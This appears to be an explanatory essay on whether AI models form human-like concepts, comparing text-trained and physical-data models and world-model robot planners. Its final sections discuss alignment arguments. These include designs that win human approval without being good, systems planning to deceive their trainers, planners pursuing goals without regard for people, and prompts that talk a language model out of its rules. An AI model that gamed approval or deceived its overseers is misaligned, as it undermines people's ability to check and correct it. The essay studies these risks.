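Comparisons between models don't reveal what any of their categories are. To find out, researchers look inside a single model. One internal number usually responds to several unrelated things, so they train a second, simpler network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each list of internal numbers x from a few patterns in a large dictionary:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m

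Each dᵢ is a fixed pattern, called a feature, and fᵢ is its strength. Training forces most strengths to zero. Researchers then examine the sequences where a feature is strong and look for what they have in common.

In 2024 Elana Simon and James Zou of Stanford University used an autoencoder to extract features from ESM2, a model trained on protein sequences, and compared them with the labels in a protein database. Up to 2,548 features in a layer matched known biology, covering up to 143 concepts such as binding sites. Individual neurons in ESM2 matched only 15 concepts. The Evo 2 team found features in its DNA model for the boundaries between the parts of a gene that the cell keeps and those it cuts out, for sites where regulatory proteins attach, and for viral DNA inside bacterial genomes. Neither model had trained on these labels, so biologists' categories can emerge from sequences alone.

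Simon and Zou also found consistent features that matched no existing label. Such a feature might reflect biology that nobody has described yet, or a quirk of the training data. These quirks can be prominent. For example, the dominant internal direction in the ESM models places working viral proteins near scrambled sequences.

When researchers compare thousands of features with hundreds of database labels, some will match by chance. To test for this, they can check a match on proteins they did not use to find it, or repeat the search on a network with random parameters. They can also strengthen a feature artificially and see whether the model's predictions change as the label implies. A feature without a label needs a laboratory experiment. None of these checks measures how much of the model's knowledge the dictionary leaves out. The researcher chooses the dictionary's size, which affects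 how finely it divides the data.

### Persons in a world of quantum fields

The philosophical version of the question comes from research on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks many human concepts are natural, meaning a wide range of minds would arrive at them because the world makes them useful. In 2024 he called this his main disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who expects advanced AI to use concepts people would find alien.

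Wentworth and his colleague David Lorell give the idea a mathematical form. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are two parts of the world and Λ is a summary. Λ is natural if it satisfies two conditions:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

Λ can be worked out from X₁ alone, and from X₂ alone

If the same bent coin is tossed in two batches of a thousand, either batch is enough to estimate its bias quite accurately. Once the bias is known, one batch gives no further help in predicting the other, so the bias is an approximately natural summary of the tosses. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if two predictors agree about the observable parts, one predictor's natural summary can be calculated from any variable the other uses to account for the link between those parts.

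Suppose a system predicts everything by calculating how quantum fields change. It would correctly predict what a person says next, but it might contain nothing that corresponds to the concept "person". Wentworth and Lorell's proof would at most imply that the concept can be calculated from the fields, which is of little use to an engineer who has to find it.

Lacking the concept of a person might do no harm if the system could judge what counts as a person by simulating a human being and reporting the answer. But training would reward correct predictions of recorded answers, and the system might make them by tracking something that merely accompanied the person, such as sound waves in one room or the contents of one computer's memory. These signals would stop matching human judgement once no one was there to answer. Testing on held-out recordings would not expose the problem if those recordings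 contained the same coincidence.

This reply is less convincing for a system trained on text. Such a system has to turn its internal state into human words billions of times, for authors in countless settings, so a shortcut that works in only one setting would predict badly. A system trained only on sensor readings never has to produce a human word or judgement, so its training may never require it to form the concept of a person.

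No system that people could build can run the full quantum calculation, so any such system has to summarise. But its summaries may differ from human concepts. A model of genomes, for example, needs some summary of which sequences go together, and "comes from a species that is often sequenced" can serve as well as "codes for a working protein".

Most of the evidence on convergence doesn't separate the two positions. Both accept that the models predict accurately, so accurate predictions don't favour either one. Similarity between image and language models is weak evidence, because people chose the photographs and wrote the captions, so both kinds of data already contained human categories. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that shared neighbours can't establish what a representation is about either, using what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If a pattern appears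 for dogs and also for foxes at dusk, correlations alone cannot show whether it stands for "dog", with some mistakes, or for "dog or fox at dusk".

The features inside protein models are relevant here because those models learned from sequences without descriptions. But Yudkowsky has written that he would not be surprised to find a concept of electrons inside an AI. He expects AI concepts to differ more from human ones when they are tied to action, and most when they involve a mind's view of itself, including human values. A binding site is much closer to an electron than to a value, so he would also expect to find a concept of one inside the protein model ESM2.

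More telling evidence would come from a model trained on recordings of people without any text, captions or labels. Researchers would look for an internal feature that represents people, then test whether it still works in situations far from the training data, such as someone in a spacesuit or a voice on a radio. They would also have to test concepts such as consent or approval, where Yudkowsky expects the match to fail. Success with "person" alone would only partly support Wentworth.

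## Human text, physical data and the limits of capability

Two models with the same concepts can differ in how much they know and how well they use that knowledge. Some researchers suspect that a model trained on human writing cannot become much more capable than the people who wrote it, and a few have therefore founded companies to train models on video and other physical data.

Going beyond human capability can mean exceeding people in knowledge, skill or breadth. A ceiling on knowledge would limit which facts a model can contain or work out. A ceiling on skill would limit how well it does one task, such as forecasting rain or proving theorems. A ceiling on breadth would limit how many different tasks it can do at a useful level. A pocket calculator is better than any person at arithmetic but has almost no breadth.

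### Predicting an author and being one

The argument that training on human text limits a language model's capability starts from the training loss, which rewards the model for matching what people wrote. If most writing on a subject is mediocre, a model that imitates it perfectly will mostly produce mediocre writing on that subject.

Eliezer Yudkowsky replies that predicting an author can be much harder than being one. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. The author picked 89 and 97 and multiplied them, but a model that receives 8,633 has to factor it to predict what follows. If the primes have 300 digits, a computer can still multiply them instantly, but nobody knows how to factor the product on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time. A model that can't factor it has a loss of nearly 1,000 bits on that line, so training would reward any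 progress. If the page listed the primes first, the model would only need to multiply them.

Ordinary writing contains milder cases of text that is harder to predict than to write. The results section of a scientific paper reports measurements that the scientists did not have to compute. To predict them from the methods section, a model would have to understand the experiment better than the scientists did when they began. News stories report events that no journalist foresaw. An essayist may spend a week on a page, while the model gets a fixed amount of computation for each token. Yudkowsky concludes that training on text keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level, and that a system shaped by this task may well think differently from people.

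Yudkowsky's argument refutes the simple version of the ceiling, but a limit on the model's output remains. Even if a model predicted every author perfectly, its sampled text would still read like those authors' writing, with the same mistakes at the same rates. Any greater ability would stay hidden until some other kind of training or prompting brought it out. One reply to him gave the extreme example of text that manipulates readers better than any person could, which would count as a prediction error because nobody in the training data would have written it.

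### Replies to Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky had also said it was a mathematical truth that a GPT's task is harder than being a human. The critic who wrote the most detailed reply under his essay agreed that predicting text has no cap at human level but rejected this comparison, because brains also predict their sensory input. To predict the signals from a retina perfectly, a brain would have to understand everything that affects the light reaching the eye, which is as open-ended as predicting the internet. The critic mentioned a friend whose work on the discovery of the Higgs boson required a mental model of what huge numbers of particle collisions do inside a complicated detector.

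Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the task of being a person, performing as well as people actually do. The critic thought this comparison was also uninformative, because neither task is simply harder: GPT-4 could not do what people do with the input from their eyes, and no person can predict web text as well as GPT-4.

If perfect prediction is equally out of reach for text and for sensory data, neither kind of data limits capability in principle. The practical question is how much a model of limited size learns from a limited amount of each, since it will leave the hardest parts unlearned. The critic pointed out that people would also gain from predicting lottery numbers, but that this is little evidence of what people can do. Random writing errors are similarly unpredictable. Another reply was that examples such as prime factors give no reason to think that networks of an affordable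 size will ever come close to perfect prediction. A defender of the essay answered that it needs only the weaker claim that training still rewards improvement in a model about as capable as a person. That claim is right, but rewarding improvement doesn't guarantee that the model will improve.

Other replies discussed an argument by Yann LeCun about long outputs. A language model continues from its own earlier words, so one mistake can lead to more. If each token has a probability e of containing an error from which the model cannot recover, the chance that n tokens are all sound is:

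(1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 1%, the chance of making no errors is 37% after 100 tokens and 0.004% after 1,000. The example in the discussion was an early ChatGPT that wrote chess commentary, which would state that a queen had been captured when it had not, and then continue as if the queen were gone. But people also make mistakes while they think, and they go back and fix them, so the formula applies only to a system that can't do this.

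### Counting a child's bytes

LeCun's best-known argument for sensory data concerns quantity. Business Today's *‘Humans get a lot smarter than that’* gives an early version, from 2023. A two-year-old who is awake for 12 hours a day has had about 32 million seconds of vision, and two million optic nerve fibres carry about 10 bytes a second each:

2 × 365 × 12 × 3,600 s × 2,000,000 × 10 bytes ≈ 6.3 × 10¹⁴ bytes

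The child had received 630 terabytes of data, about 30 times as much as a language model of the time. LeCun counted the model's training data, about 10¹³ tokens, as 20 terabytes.

The later version of LeCun's argument, in IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, uses a four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours and takes in data at 2 megabytes a second, a tenth of the earlier rate. The child's total is then 115 terabytes. The model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens of three bytes each, or 60 to 90 terabytes. LeCun rounds both totals to 100 terabytes and concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. The text is still far more than anyone could read, since 30 trillion words would take about 460,000 years at 250 words a minute for 12 hours a day.

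The tenfold drop in the assumed rate suggests how uncertain the comparison is. Other estimates put the optic nerve's capacity at 1 to 10 megabits a second, and *On the efficiency of human intelligence* (2023) estimates 474 kilobits a second for all the senses combined. The table applies each rate to the same 16,000 hours and compares the result with 60 to 90 terabytes of text.

| Assumed rate | Bytes per second | Total by age four | Ratio to the model's text |
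|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun, 2023 | 20 million | 1,150 TB | 13 to 19 |
| LeCun, later version | 2 million | 115 TB | 1.3 to 1.9 |
| Optic nerve, high estimate | 1.25 million | 72 TB | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| Optic nerve, low estimate | 125,000 | 7.2 TB | 0.08 to 0.12 |
| All senses, 474 kilobits | 59,000 | 3.4 TB | 0.04 to 0.06 |

Depending on the rate assumed, the child has received nearly twenty times as much data as the model or about a twentieth as much. A comment on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* points out that leading models train on images as well as text, and that a fair comparison would count both.

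### What the bytes are worth

A learner gains nothing from data it could already predict, and nothing lasting from random noise. At LeCun's later rate, a child who looks at a kitchen wall for an hour receives 7.2 gigabytes, but nearly all of it is repetition, and much of the rest is unpredictable detail.

LeCun has said that there is more to learn from video than from text because video is more redundant. A learner does need some redundancy, since no model can predict one part of the data from another if the parts have nothing in common. But a year of video of one pendulum is extremely redundant and teaches little more than its first few minutes. Text is redundant too, as *On the efficiency of human intelligence* notes. At Shannon's estimate of about one bit per character, 75 terabytes of English would contain roughly 9 terabytes of information, but nobody has a comparable estimate for what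 a child sees.

Text also condenses the observations of many people. The mass of the Earth, 5.97 × 10²⁴ kg, takes about 15 characters to write down. A child can look at the ground and the sky for four years without learning it, and scientists needed delicate laboratory measurements of gravity to work it out. But few people write down how a full jug feels as it tips. Martin Hebert, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, makes a similar point in ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026), where he says that the hand's movement and contact with the cup when picking up a coffee mug are much more complex than predicting the next word.

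Blind people are a better test of LeCun's argument than the byte counts. They develop normal intelligence without the terabytes of data the optic nerve usually carries. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months, yet she earned a university degree and wrote books. Her case shows that a person can manage with a small fraction of the usual sensory data, but not that a mind needs no physical experience, because she still had touch and movement. Chimpanzees, by contrast, receive about as much visual data as a child does and climb better, but without language they never learn astronomy. Their brains are also smaller, so language alone doesn't explain the difference.

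Children need far less language than models do. Frank (2023) puts a soft upper bound on the speech a child hears at about a million words a month, or 60 million words by age five and 200 million by age twenty. GPT-3 trained on 500 billion tokens, 2,500 times the total at age twenty, and a current model trained on 20 trillion tokens gets about 100,000 times that total. Sensory experience could explain this gap, as LeCun believes. The brain may also learn more from each word because evolution gave it a better inductive bias. The human genome holds less than 800 megabytes, which is enough to encode a good way of learning but far too little for a library's worth of text. Comparing the amounts of data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

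### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with an unreleased version of Claude, the company's language model. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are distributed, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which software checks every logical step.

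The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent checkers had accepted every step. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution. It had not decided by early December whether a proof found with AI qualifies, according to Forshaw's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (2026).

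According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge chose the approach, which builds on a 1969 proof by Sergei Stepanov of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's method relies on a step from calculus that fails for whole numbers, and Alpöge found a chain of transformations to replace it. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end, and that he was not yet expert in the parts it had supplied.

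The Riemann proof is strong evidence against a ceiling on skill. A model pretrained on human text supplied steps that no person had written, on a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 167 years. The proof also counters LeCun's argument about accumulating errors, at least where a checker exists. If each of the 17 million lines had a one-in-a-million chance of a permanent error, the whole proof would have only about a 4 in 100 million chance of being sound. Lean rejects faulty lines, so the model can retry each one until it is right.

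But mathematics is a special case because theorems follow from axioms already in the text. A model can't deduce from anything in a library whether a new drug damages the liver; it would need an experiment. The proof is therefore little evidence about whether text limits what a model can know about the physical world.

It also does not isolate the effect of text, because Alpöge steered the work and developers train such models with reinforcement learning after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the attempts that earned a reward more likely. *The sample efficiency black hole* describes this as a way of generating data. A program called a verifier checks the answers and picks out the successful attempts, and the model learns to predict them much as it learned to predict web pages.

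This works only if the model sometimes succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model has probability p of succeeding on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 63% when p is one in a thousand, but only one in a million when p is one in a billion. Pretraining on human text can raise p enough for reinforcement learning to start. To measure what text contributed to a result like Alpöge's, researchers would have to test the same model before and after its reinforcement learning. Even that would not isolate the contribution of text, since the model may also have trained on images.

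### Silver and Sutton's case for experience

The reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argued in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that AI should learn mainly from the consequences of its own actions. They expect progress from human data to slow in fields such as mathematics and science, because developers have already used most of the good data and because it cannot contain theorems and technologies that no one has discovered yet. They cite AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

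Silver and Sutton attribute part of the limit on capability to the reward. If a person rates a plan by reading it, a model cannot learn a plan whose merits the rater doesn't recognise. Rewards based on measured results, such as the strength of a new material, don't have this limit. They also warn that a system trained to reason like people inherits their errors. A system trained on the reasoning of physicists 300 years ago would have thought in Newtonian terms, and physicists needed experiments to move beyond Newton's theory.

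Silver's earlier work on the board game Go is the most direct test of whether training on human data limits capability. In 2017 his team trained two networks of the same design, one to predict the moves of strong human players and the other only by playing against itself. The first was better at predicting human moves, but the second beat it within 24 hours of training.

Learning from experience works well in Go because a computer can simulate the game perfectly and with little computation. In a debate with LeCun in December 2025, Adam Brown of Google DeepMind used AlphaGo, the predecessor of these Go programs, to argue that a system that learns slowly can still overtake people. According to 林's *楊立昆再潑LLM冷水*, LeCun replied that relying entirely on predicting the next word would still not lead to AI that understands the world.

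Experience in Silver and Sutton's sense often comes from software rather than physical measurements. A simulated Go board and a proof checker, for example, both follow rules people wrote. When the reward is a physical measurement, each attempt takes as long as the experiment. A model can check thousands of lines of proof in less time than a laboratory takes to grow one batch of cells.

Reinforcement learning also still relies on human work. *The sample efficiency black hole* reports that each new skill requires at least hundreds of experts to write example solutions and grading rules. Wherever no verifier exists, their judgement sets the reward, which is the situation Silver and Sutton warn about.

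### High skill on few tasks

Weather models are the best evidence that physical data can take a model past human experts. GraphCast and its successors forecast ordinary weather better than simulators built on decades of meteorologists' work, though the evidence on extremes is mixed. But these models can only forecast weather. They cannot explain their forecasts or advise a farmer on when to harvest, and they would need retraining to forecast river levels. Their knowledge is also hard for people to use because it is stored as parameters, not as rules that someone could teach.

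After Elon Musk called the Riemann proof a sign of superintelligence, LeCun questioned the breadth of AI's abilities. In a post quoted in NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), he wrote that there was still no level-5 autonomous driving, meaning a car that can drive itself anywhere without a person ready to take over. He added that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours of practice, and that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do.

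The gap LeCun describes is real, but his example is evidence against physical data as the remedy. He says in the same post that companies have billions of hours of driving data. One billion hours is 62,500 times the waking life of a four-year-old, so if driving is still unsolved, a lack of recordings can't be the reason. One reader replied that the 17-year-old had trained for 17 years, which better explains why 20 hours of driving practice is enough. A teenager has varied experience before learning to drive, while the recordings mostly show roads. This suggests that variety matters more than volume, as it did for the video models that learned from many combinations of objects.

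Another possible reason is the way models learn. LeCun's argument for JEPA concerns architecture and loss, and it could be true even if text and video were equally good sources of data.

### World-model companies

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 to start Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI) in Paris. The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* reports that the company has raised $1.03 billion. It plans to build models that, like JEPA, predict the consequences of actions in a learned representation. AMI wants to work first with manufacturers, biomedical firms and robotics companies that have a lot of data, and later to build a "universal world model". LeCun did not give a date for the first model. He acknowledged that language models are becoming very good at writing code and will probably become more useful. This is consistent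 with a limit on the breadth of their abilities but not on every skill. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that he repeated his argument at a conference in Paris in July.

Other companies use the term "world model" for different products. World Labs, founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, wants models that learn the structure of space and time, such as how a garden looks from an angle no camera has recorded. ABC News also describes Overworld, a small Rhode Island company building video game scenes that change as a character moves through them. Its founder, Louis Castricato, left a doctorate on language models because he thought the fundamental research on them was finished.

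A convincing game world would be weak evidence for LeCun's position, because a scene can look right while objects in it fall at the wrong rate. A robot that learned an unfamiliar task from a few examples would be better evidence. Generalist's robot models, pretrained on recordings from devices that people wore, already offer some evidence of this kind, though the company ran the tests itself. Even if AMI succeeded, the cause could be either the data or the loss, since it would have changed both. Only a version trained on text with the same loss and the same amount of computing could show which was responsible.

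## From predicting the world to acting in it

A language model can act as soon as its pretraining ends. If the input is a question, the words it predicts will come next are an answer, and a program can send them straight to the person who asked. A weather model's forecast of rain does nothing until a farmer decides whether to bring in the hay. To build something that acts out of a model of weather or video, developers have to add a goal and a way of choosing actions:

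language model: next word drawn from P(word | text so far)

planner: action = the a that makes C(predicted state after a) smallest

Here C is a cost that measures how far a predicted state is from the goal.

Human writing therefore gives a language model both knowledge and a pattern of behaviour. Text is full of people answering questions, refusing requests and apologising, and a model that predicts such text well can do the same. Later training with rewards starts from this pattern and changes it, but a model pretrained on pressure readings has no such pattern.

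Some physical data include actions. Generalist's GEN-1 was trained on data from devices that recorded people's hand movements in a form a robot can repeat, so the movement it predicts next can be used as the robot's next action. Online video shows hands moving but doesn't include the commands that would make a robot's arm do the same, and a weather archive contains no one's actions.

Recordings show which events usually follow others, but this can differ from what would happen if someone intervened. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down does not cause one, and a planner that relied on the correlation might try to prevent storms by holding the needle up. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) describes this difference using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's levels of reasoning, which separate observing from intervening. A model meant for planning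 therefore needs examples of actions and their results.

Developers can reuse a world model for different tasks. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a new task requires a new reward and new training. Oh points out that a world model separates learning how the world works from deciding what to do, so a new task may need only a new goal.

### How V-JEPA 2 chooses a movement

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe a planner that Meta built this way. It works as follows:

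1. An encoder with up to 1 billion parameters learns from more than 1 million hours of online video and 1 million images, without captions, by predicting representations of the hidden parts.
2. The researchers freeze the encoder and train a new predictor, with about 300 million parameters, on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm that people steered by remote control. Each frame comes with seven numbers for the position, orientation and opening of the gripper, and an action is the change in these numbers from one frame to the next. The predictor learns to get from the current frame and an action to the representation of the next frame.
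3. A person supplies a photograph of the desired result, and the encoder turns it into a representation, z_g.
4. A search program looks for the action whose predicted result is closest to z_g.
5. The robot carries out the action, the camera takes a new picture, and the search starts again.

The cost that the search minimizes is:

cost(a) = ‖P(a, s, z) − z_g‖₁

In the formula, z is the representation of the current frame, s is the state of the gripper, P is the predictor, and the double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences. The program draws 800 random actions, predicts the result of each, and keeps the ten that give the formula its lowest values. It then draws the next 800 from around those ten. After ten rounds, it sends the robot the average of the final ten. Computing one movement takes about 16 seconds.

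The robot recordings had no labels for the task or for whether the attempt succeeded. If a recording shows a robot dropping a cup, a model trained to imitate it learns to drop cups, but the predictor learns what happens when the gripper opens. The online video was less neutral because the team filtered it. From the largest source, they kept about 115 million of 316 million scenes, choosing those that resembled existing collections of people doing things such as cooking.

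Assran and colleagues tested the system in two laboratories that did not appear in the robot data, and compared it with Octo, a model that imitates demonstrations. Octo had been pretrained on more than a million robot recordings, then trained further on all of Droid, the public collection that the 62 hours came from.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 planner | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
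| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and put it elsewhere | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and put it elsewhere | 65% | 10% |

Most of these figures come from 20 attempts. Moving a cup to another place requires grasping it, yet moving it succeeded 16 times and grasping alone succeeded 13 times, so small differences in the table mean little. The gap with Octo on the cup is too large to be due to chance.

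The team also planned with Cosmos, a video generator with 7 billion parameters. Planning each movement took four minutes, even though the search tried only 80 candidates at a time, and the robot never completed a pick-and-place task. This is some evidence that predicting representations gives better planning for the same amount of computation. But nobody had reported controlling a robot with Cosmos before, and a team that specialised in it might do better.

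### Where the goal comes from

People supplied every goal. For the pick-and-place tasks, they provided three photographs, which showed the object in the gripper, near its destination and in place. The system worked towards the first photograph for four steps, the second for ten and the third for four. People had therefore divided the task into stages, and the system did not decide what to do or when the task was done.

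*RoboJEPA*, a successor from October 2026, needs only one photograph. To take the photograph, the researchers ran the arm through a programmed motion and placed the object in its gripper by hand. They trained the predictors on recordings from 12 kinds of robot, including about 6,700 hours with actions. They also ran π0-FAST and π0.5, two models that follow written instructions and learned by imitation.

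| Task on a real robot | RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | π0-FAST | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 67% | 22% | 5% |
| Lift an object | 50% | 12% | 0% |
| Pick and place | 27% | 40% | 53% |

The researchers do not consider these results directly comparable, because the goals and the training differ. The imitators did best on the hardest task and worst on easier ones. The researchers suspect this is because the demonstrations in Droid are mostly pick-and-place and rarely use words like "lift". One can therefore partly predict how an imitator will do from what people demonstrated. A planner given a photograph of the goal does not depend on such words.

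Assran and colleagues would like future versions of their system to accept goals in ordinary language, which is more convenient than taking photographs. Human writing would then enter the system through its goals, even if the world model had never trained on any. Oh lists building systems that form their own goals as an unsolved problem.

### How errors show in behaviour

A wrong prediction can send the robot arm in the wrong direction. V-JEPA 2's predictor has to infer from the camera image which way the arm will move, often without the robot's base in view. The error in the inferred direction grew almost in proportion to the change in camera position, and the team manually tried several positions before settling on one.

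If the arm makes a movement of the right length but θ degrees off course, the remaining distance shrinks by a factor of:

2 sin(θ/2)

At 20 degrees, each movement leaves 35% of the remaining distance, so the arm approaches in a curve and has only 4% of the distance left after three movements. At 60 degrees, each movement leaves all of it, so the arm never gets closer. In the tests, the arm always came within 4 cm of the target, because each new picture corrected part of the previous error.

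New images help less once the robot has dropped an object. RoboJEPA's smaller models often opened the gripper by accident after grasping an object and dropped it, and only models with at least 2 billion parameters kept it closed. When an appliance stood between the arm and its target, models with fewer than 300 million parameters left the arm stuck on the wrong side. Larger models reliably moved the arm around the appliance only after training on predictions ten steps ahead instead of two, because a planner that cannot predict far enough treats a detour as a mistake.

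An error in the goal measure is harder to notice. V-JEPA 2 divides a picture into 256 patches and adds up their differences from the goal. If a cup covers 5 patches and the arm 50, a plan that brings the arm to the right place without the cup could remove most of the difference. RoboJEPA's pushing test rules out this shortcut by starting and ending with the arm in the same position, so only the object moves. No model trained with fewer than about 10²² operations succeeded at it.

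*Slot-JEPA* (2026) separates errors in prediction from errors in the goal measure, which estimates how far the arm is from its goal. On a set of robot-arm tasks, planning with V-JEPA 2.1, the newer encoder that RoboJEPA also uses, succeeded 35.2% of the time. A better predictor with the same representation and goal measure raised this to 58.3%, and *Slot-JEPA*'s own method, which represents a scene as objects instead of patches, reached 86.1%. The V-JEPA 2.1 goal measure followed the arm's true distance from the goal less closely than *Slot-JEPA*'s did, even when calculated from real camera images instead of predictions. So a perfect predictor would not have fixed all the failures, because the planner would still have relied on a slightly inaccurate goal measure.

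### Two ways to foresee behaviour

People can guess what a language model will do by asking what a person would write next. Anyone can do this without tools on almost any subject, and it predicts many of the model's mistakes, such as popular misconceptions. It works less well the more a developer has trained the model with rewards for results, because behaviour that earns a reward need not resemble anything people wrote. A model that writes what a person would write may still behave badly, since people also write lies and threats.

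The question has no clear meaning for a planner built on physical data. Its users have to rely on measurements instead.

Calibration is the easiest to measure. If a model is well calibrated, about 30% of the events it gives a 30% probability will happen. Over 100 such forecasts, between 25 and 35 events would be normal, and 45 would be strong evidence of poor calibration. Checking calibration takes far more data when the event is rare, because a robot that drops what it is holding 1% of the time will often get through 100 trials without a drop. A model that is well calibrated in familiar conditions may not be in new ones.

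Conservation laws can be used to check predictions without a record of past forecasts. For example, the total amount of water in a jug and a glass should be the same before and after pouring. But a video in which nothing moves also passes this check, and a model that fails a physical check is not always worse than one that passes, as Sun and colleagues' cyclone networks showed.

The third check is possible only with planners, which calculate a movement before they make it, so software can inspect the movement and block it. Assran and colleagues limited every movement to about 13 cm, because larger ones were rare in the training data. That limit holds no matter how wrong the predictor is. They also trained a separate network to turn predicted representations into pictures. In the pictures, a cup correctly moved with the arm when the gripper was closed and stayed in place when the gripper was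 open. In a longer prediction, the cup ended up slightly too low.

A planned action may look good only because the prediction is wrong. If all 800 candidate movements were equally good and the errors in judging them were independent, the best-looking one would appear better than it is by about 3.2 times the typical error. Similar movements have similar errors, so the real effect is smaller, but a larger search increases it.

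Using a second model as a judge does not fully solve this. Mei, Yin and colleagues (2026) report in *Robotic Video World Models* that developers increasingly test robot control programs inside video models, which is cheaper than setting up real robots. They also list objects that appear, vanish or deform among the common faults of such models. If the judge learned from the same recordings as the planner, it may approve movements the planner chose by mistake. Similarly, the models of matter agreed with one another while all predicting badly.

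People can predict a language model's behaviour roughly across most situations, but they can predict a planner's behaviour precisely only in the respects that someone has thought to measure. For a robot that moves boxes in a closed cell, those measurements are probably more useful than a rough general prediction. In a home, there is no obvious limit to what someone would need to measure.

### The case for keeping human models out

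Some alignment researchers have argued that a powerful system would be safer if it knew little about people. Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant made this case in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) with the example of an advanced AI system that designs a transit network for a new city. People examine the design in a test environment and like it. If the system had no model of people, their approval is good evidence that the design is good, because nothing in the design process was aimed at getting approval. If the system did model people, the design may only be good at winning approval, and the people examining it cannot easily tell whether it is.

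The argument is about whether a check is independent. An inspector who misses one flaw in ten is still useful if the flaws occur at random. Once a designer can predict which flaws the inspector misses, those flaws remain in the design.

In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), Evan Hubinger turned the idea into a plan called STEM AI. Developers would train a system only on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and use tools that examine its internal workings to check that it is not reasoning about anything else. A system that does not represent its trainers could not plan to deceive them. It would be useless for jobs that involve dealing with people, but it might design new materials or drugs.

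Weather and protein models are already close to this proposal, though only on narrow tasks. They don't represent people or make plans to deceive them. The remaining danger comes from their users, since knowing how molecules bind helps people design poisons as well as medicines.

Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that information about people leaks into data on other subjects, and V-JEPA 2 supports this. It was pretrained without text, but with a small added network trained on labelled kitchen videos, it predicted what a person would do one second later better than earlier systems built for that purpose. The correct action was among its top five predictions about 40% of the time, averaged over the types of action. Most online video shows people, so a model that predicts it well will model people. To follow Hubinger's proposal, developers would have to leave out most video and nearly all recordings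 of human work, which are the physical data that have helped robots most.

### The case for keeping human conduct

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who studies how brain-like AI might work, argues nearly the opposite in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025). In his view, the pretraining of language models turns observations directly into behaviour, which brains do not do. A nurse, for example, may know exactly what an angry patient is about to say, but she doesn't say it herself. Byrnes thinks language models owe much of their decent behaviour to this quirk. He expects more powerful future systems to choose actions by planning and reward, as V-JEPA 2 does on a tiny scale, and to pursue their goals without regard for people unless someone works out how to build that regard in.

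V-JEPA 2's cost function illustrates the worry. If a glass of water stands between the arm and its target, the function penalizes knocking it over only as much as the spill changes the final picture. Nobody told the system that spilling is bad, and it may not have learned this from the robot data. A language model asked to plan the same movement would probably mention the glass, because people do when they write about moving things around a table. GEN-1.5's unrequested tidying may be another example of behavior learned from the recordings.

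There are two serious objections to Byrnes's argument. Human conduct includes cruelty, so a system that copies people is only as safe as the conduct it copies. And a planner that can move a gripper 13 cm at a time is not dangerous in the way he describes, so the argument depends on how powerful such systems become and whether their developers leave out human examples. Many developers will include them, since imitation is an easy way to teach a robot useful habits.

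Hubinger and Byrnes disagree less than they seem to, because Hubinger has in mind a system that answers technical questions, while Byrnes is concerned with systems that act on their own. A system that only answers questions about alloys can do without a model of people, but a kitchen robot has to detect people to avoid hurting them. Predicting where a person will step next does not give the robot the goal of avoiding them. The worst combination would be a system that has learned to predict people from video but has learned nothing from them about how to behave.

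### LeCun's case for explicit objectives

Yann LeCun thinks that a planner is safer than a language model because of its explicit cost. In his account, nothing forces a language model's output to obey a rule, and a clever prompt can talk it out of one. In what he calls objective-driven AI, the system can only produce actions that minimize a cost, and developers can include guardrails in that cost:

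action = the a that makes task cost + Σ wᵢ · guardrailᵢ smallest

Each guardrail is a penalty for something the system should avoid, such as touching a person, and wᵢ is its weight. Suppose a robot can take a short path, which adds 2 to the total, or a detour, which adds 10, and touching a person adds 100. If the robot predicts a 5% chance of touching someone on the short path, the total for that path is 2 + 5 = 7, so it takes the short path. At 10% the total is 12, so it takes the detour. An engineer who thinks a 5% risk is too high can raise the penalty to 1,000 and work out in advance how the robot's choices will change, whereas a language model has no such number to adjust.

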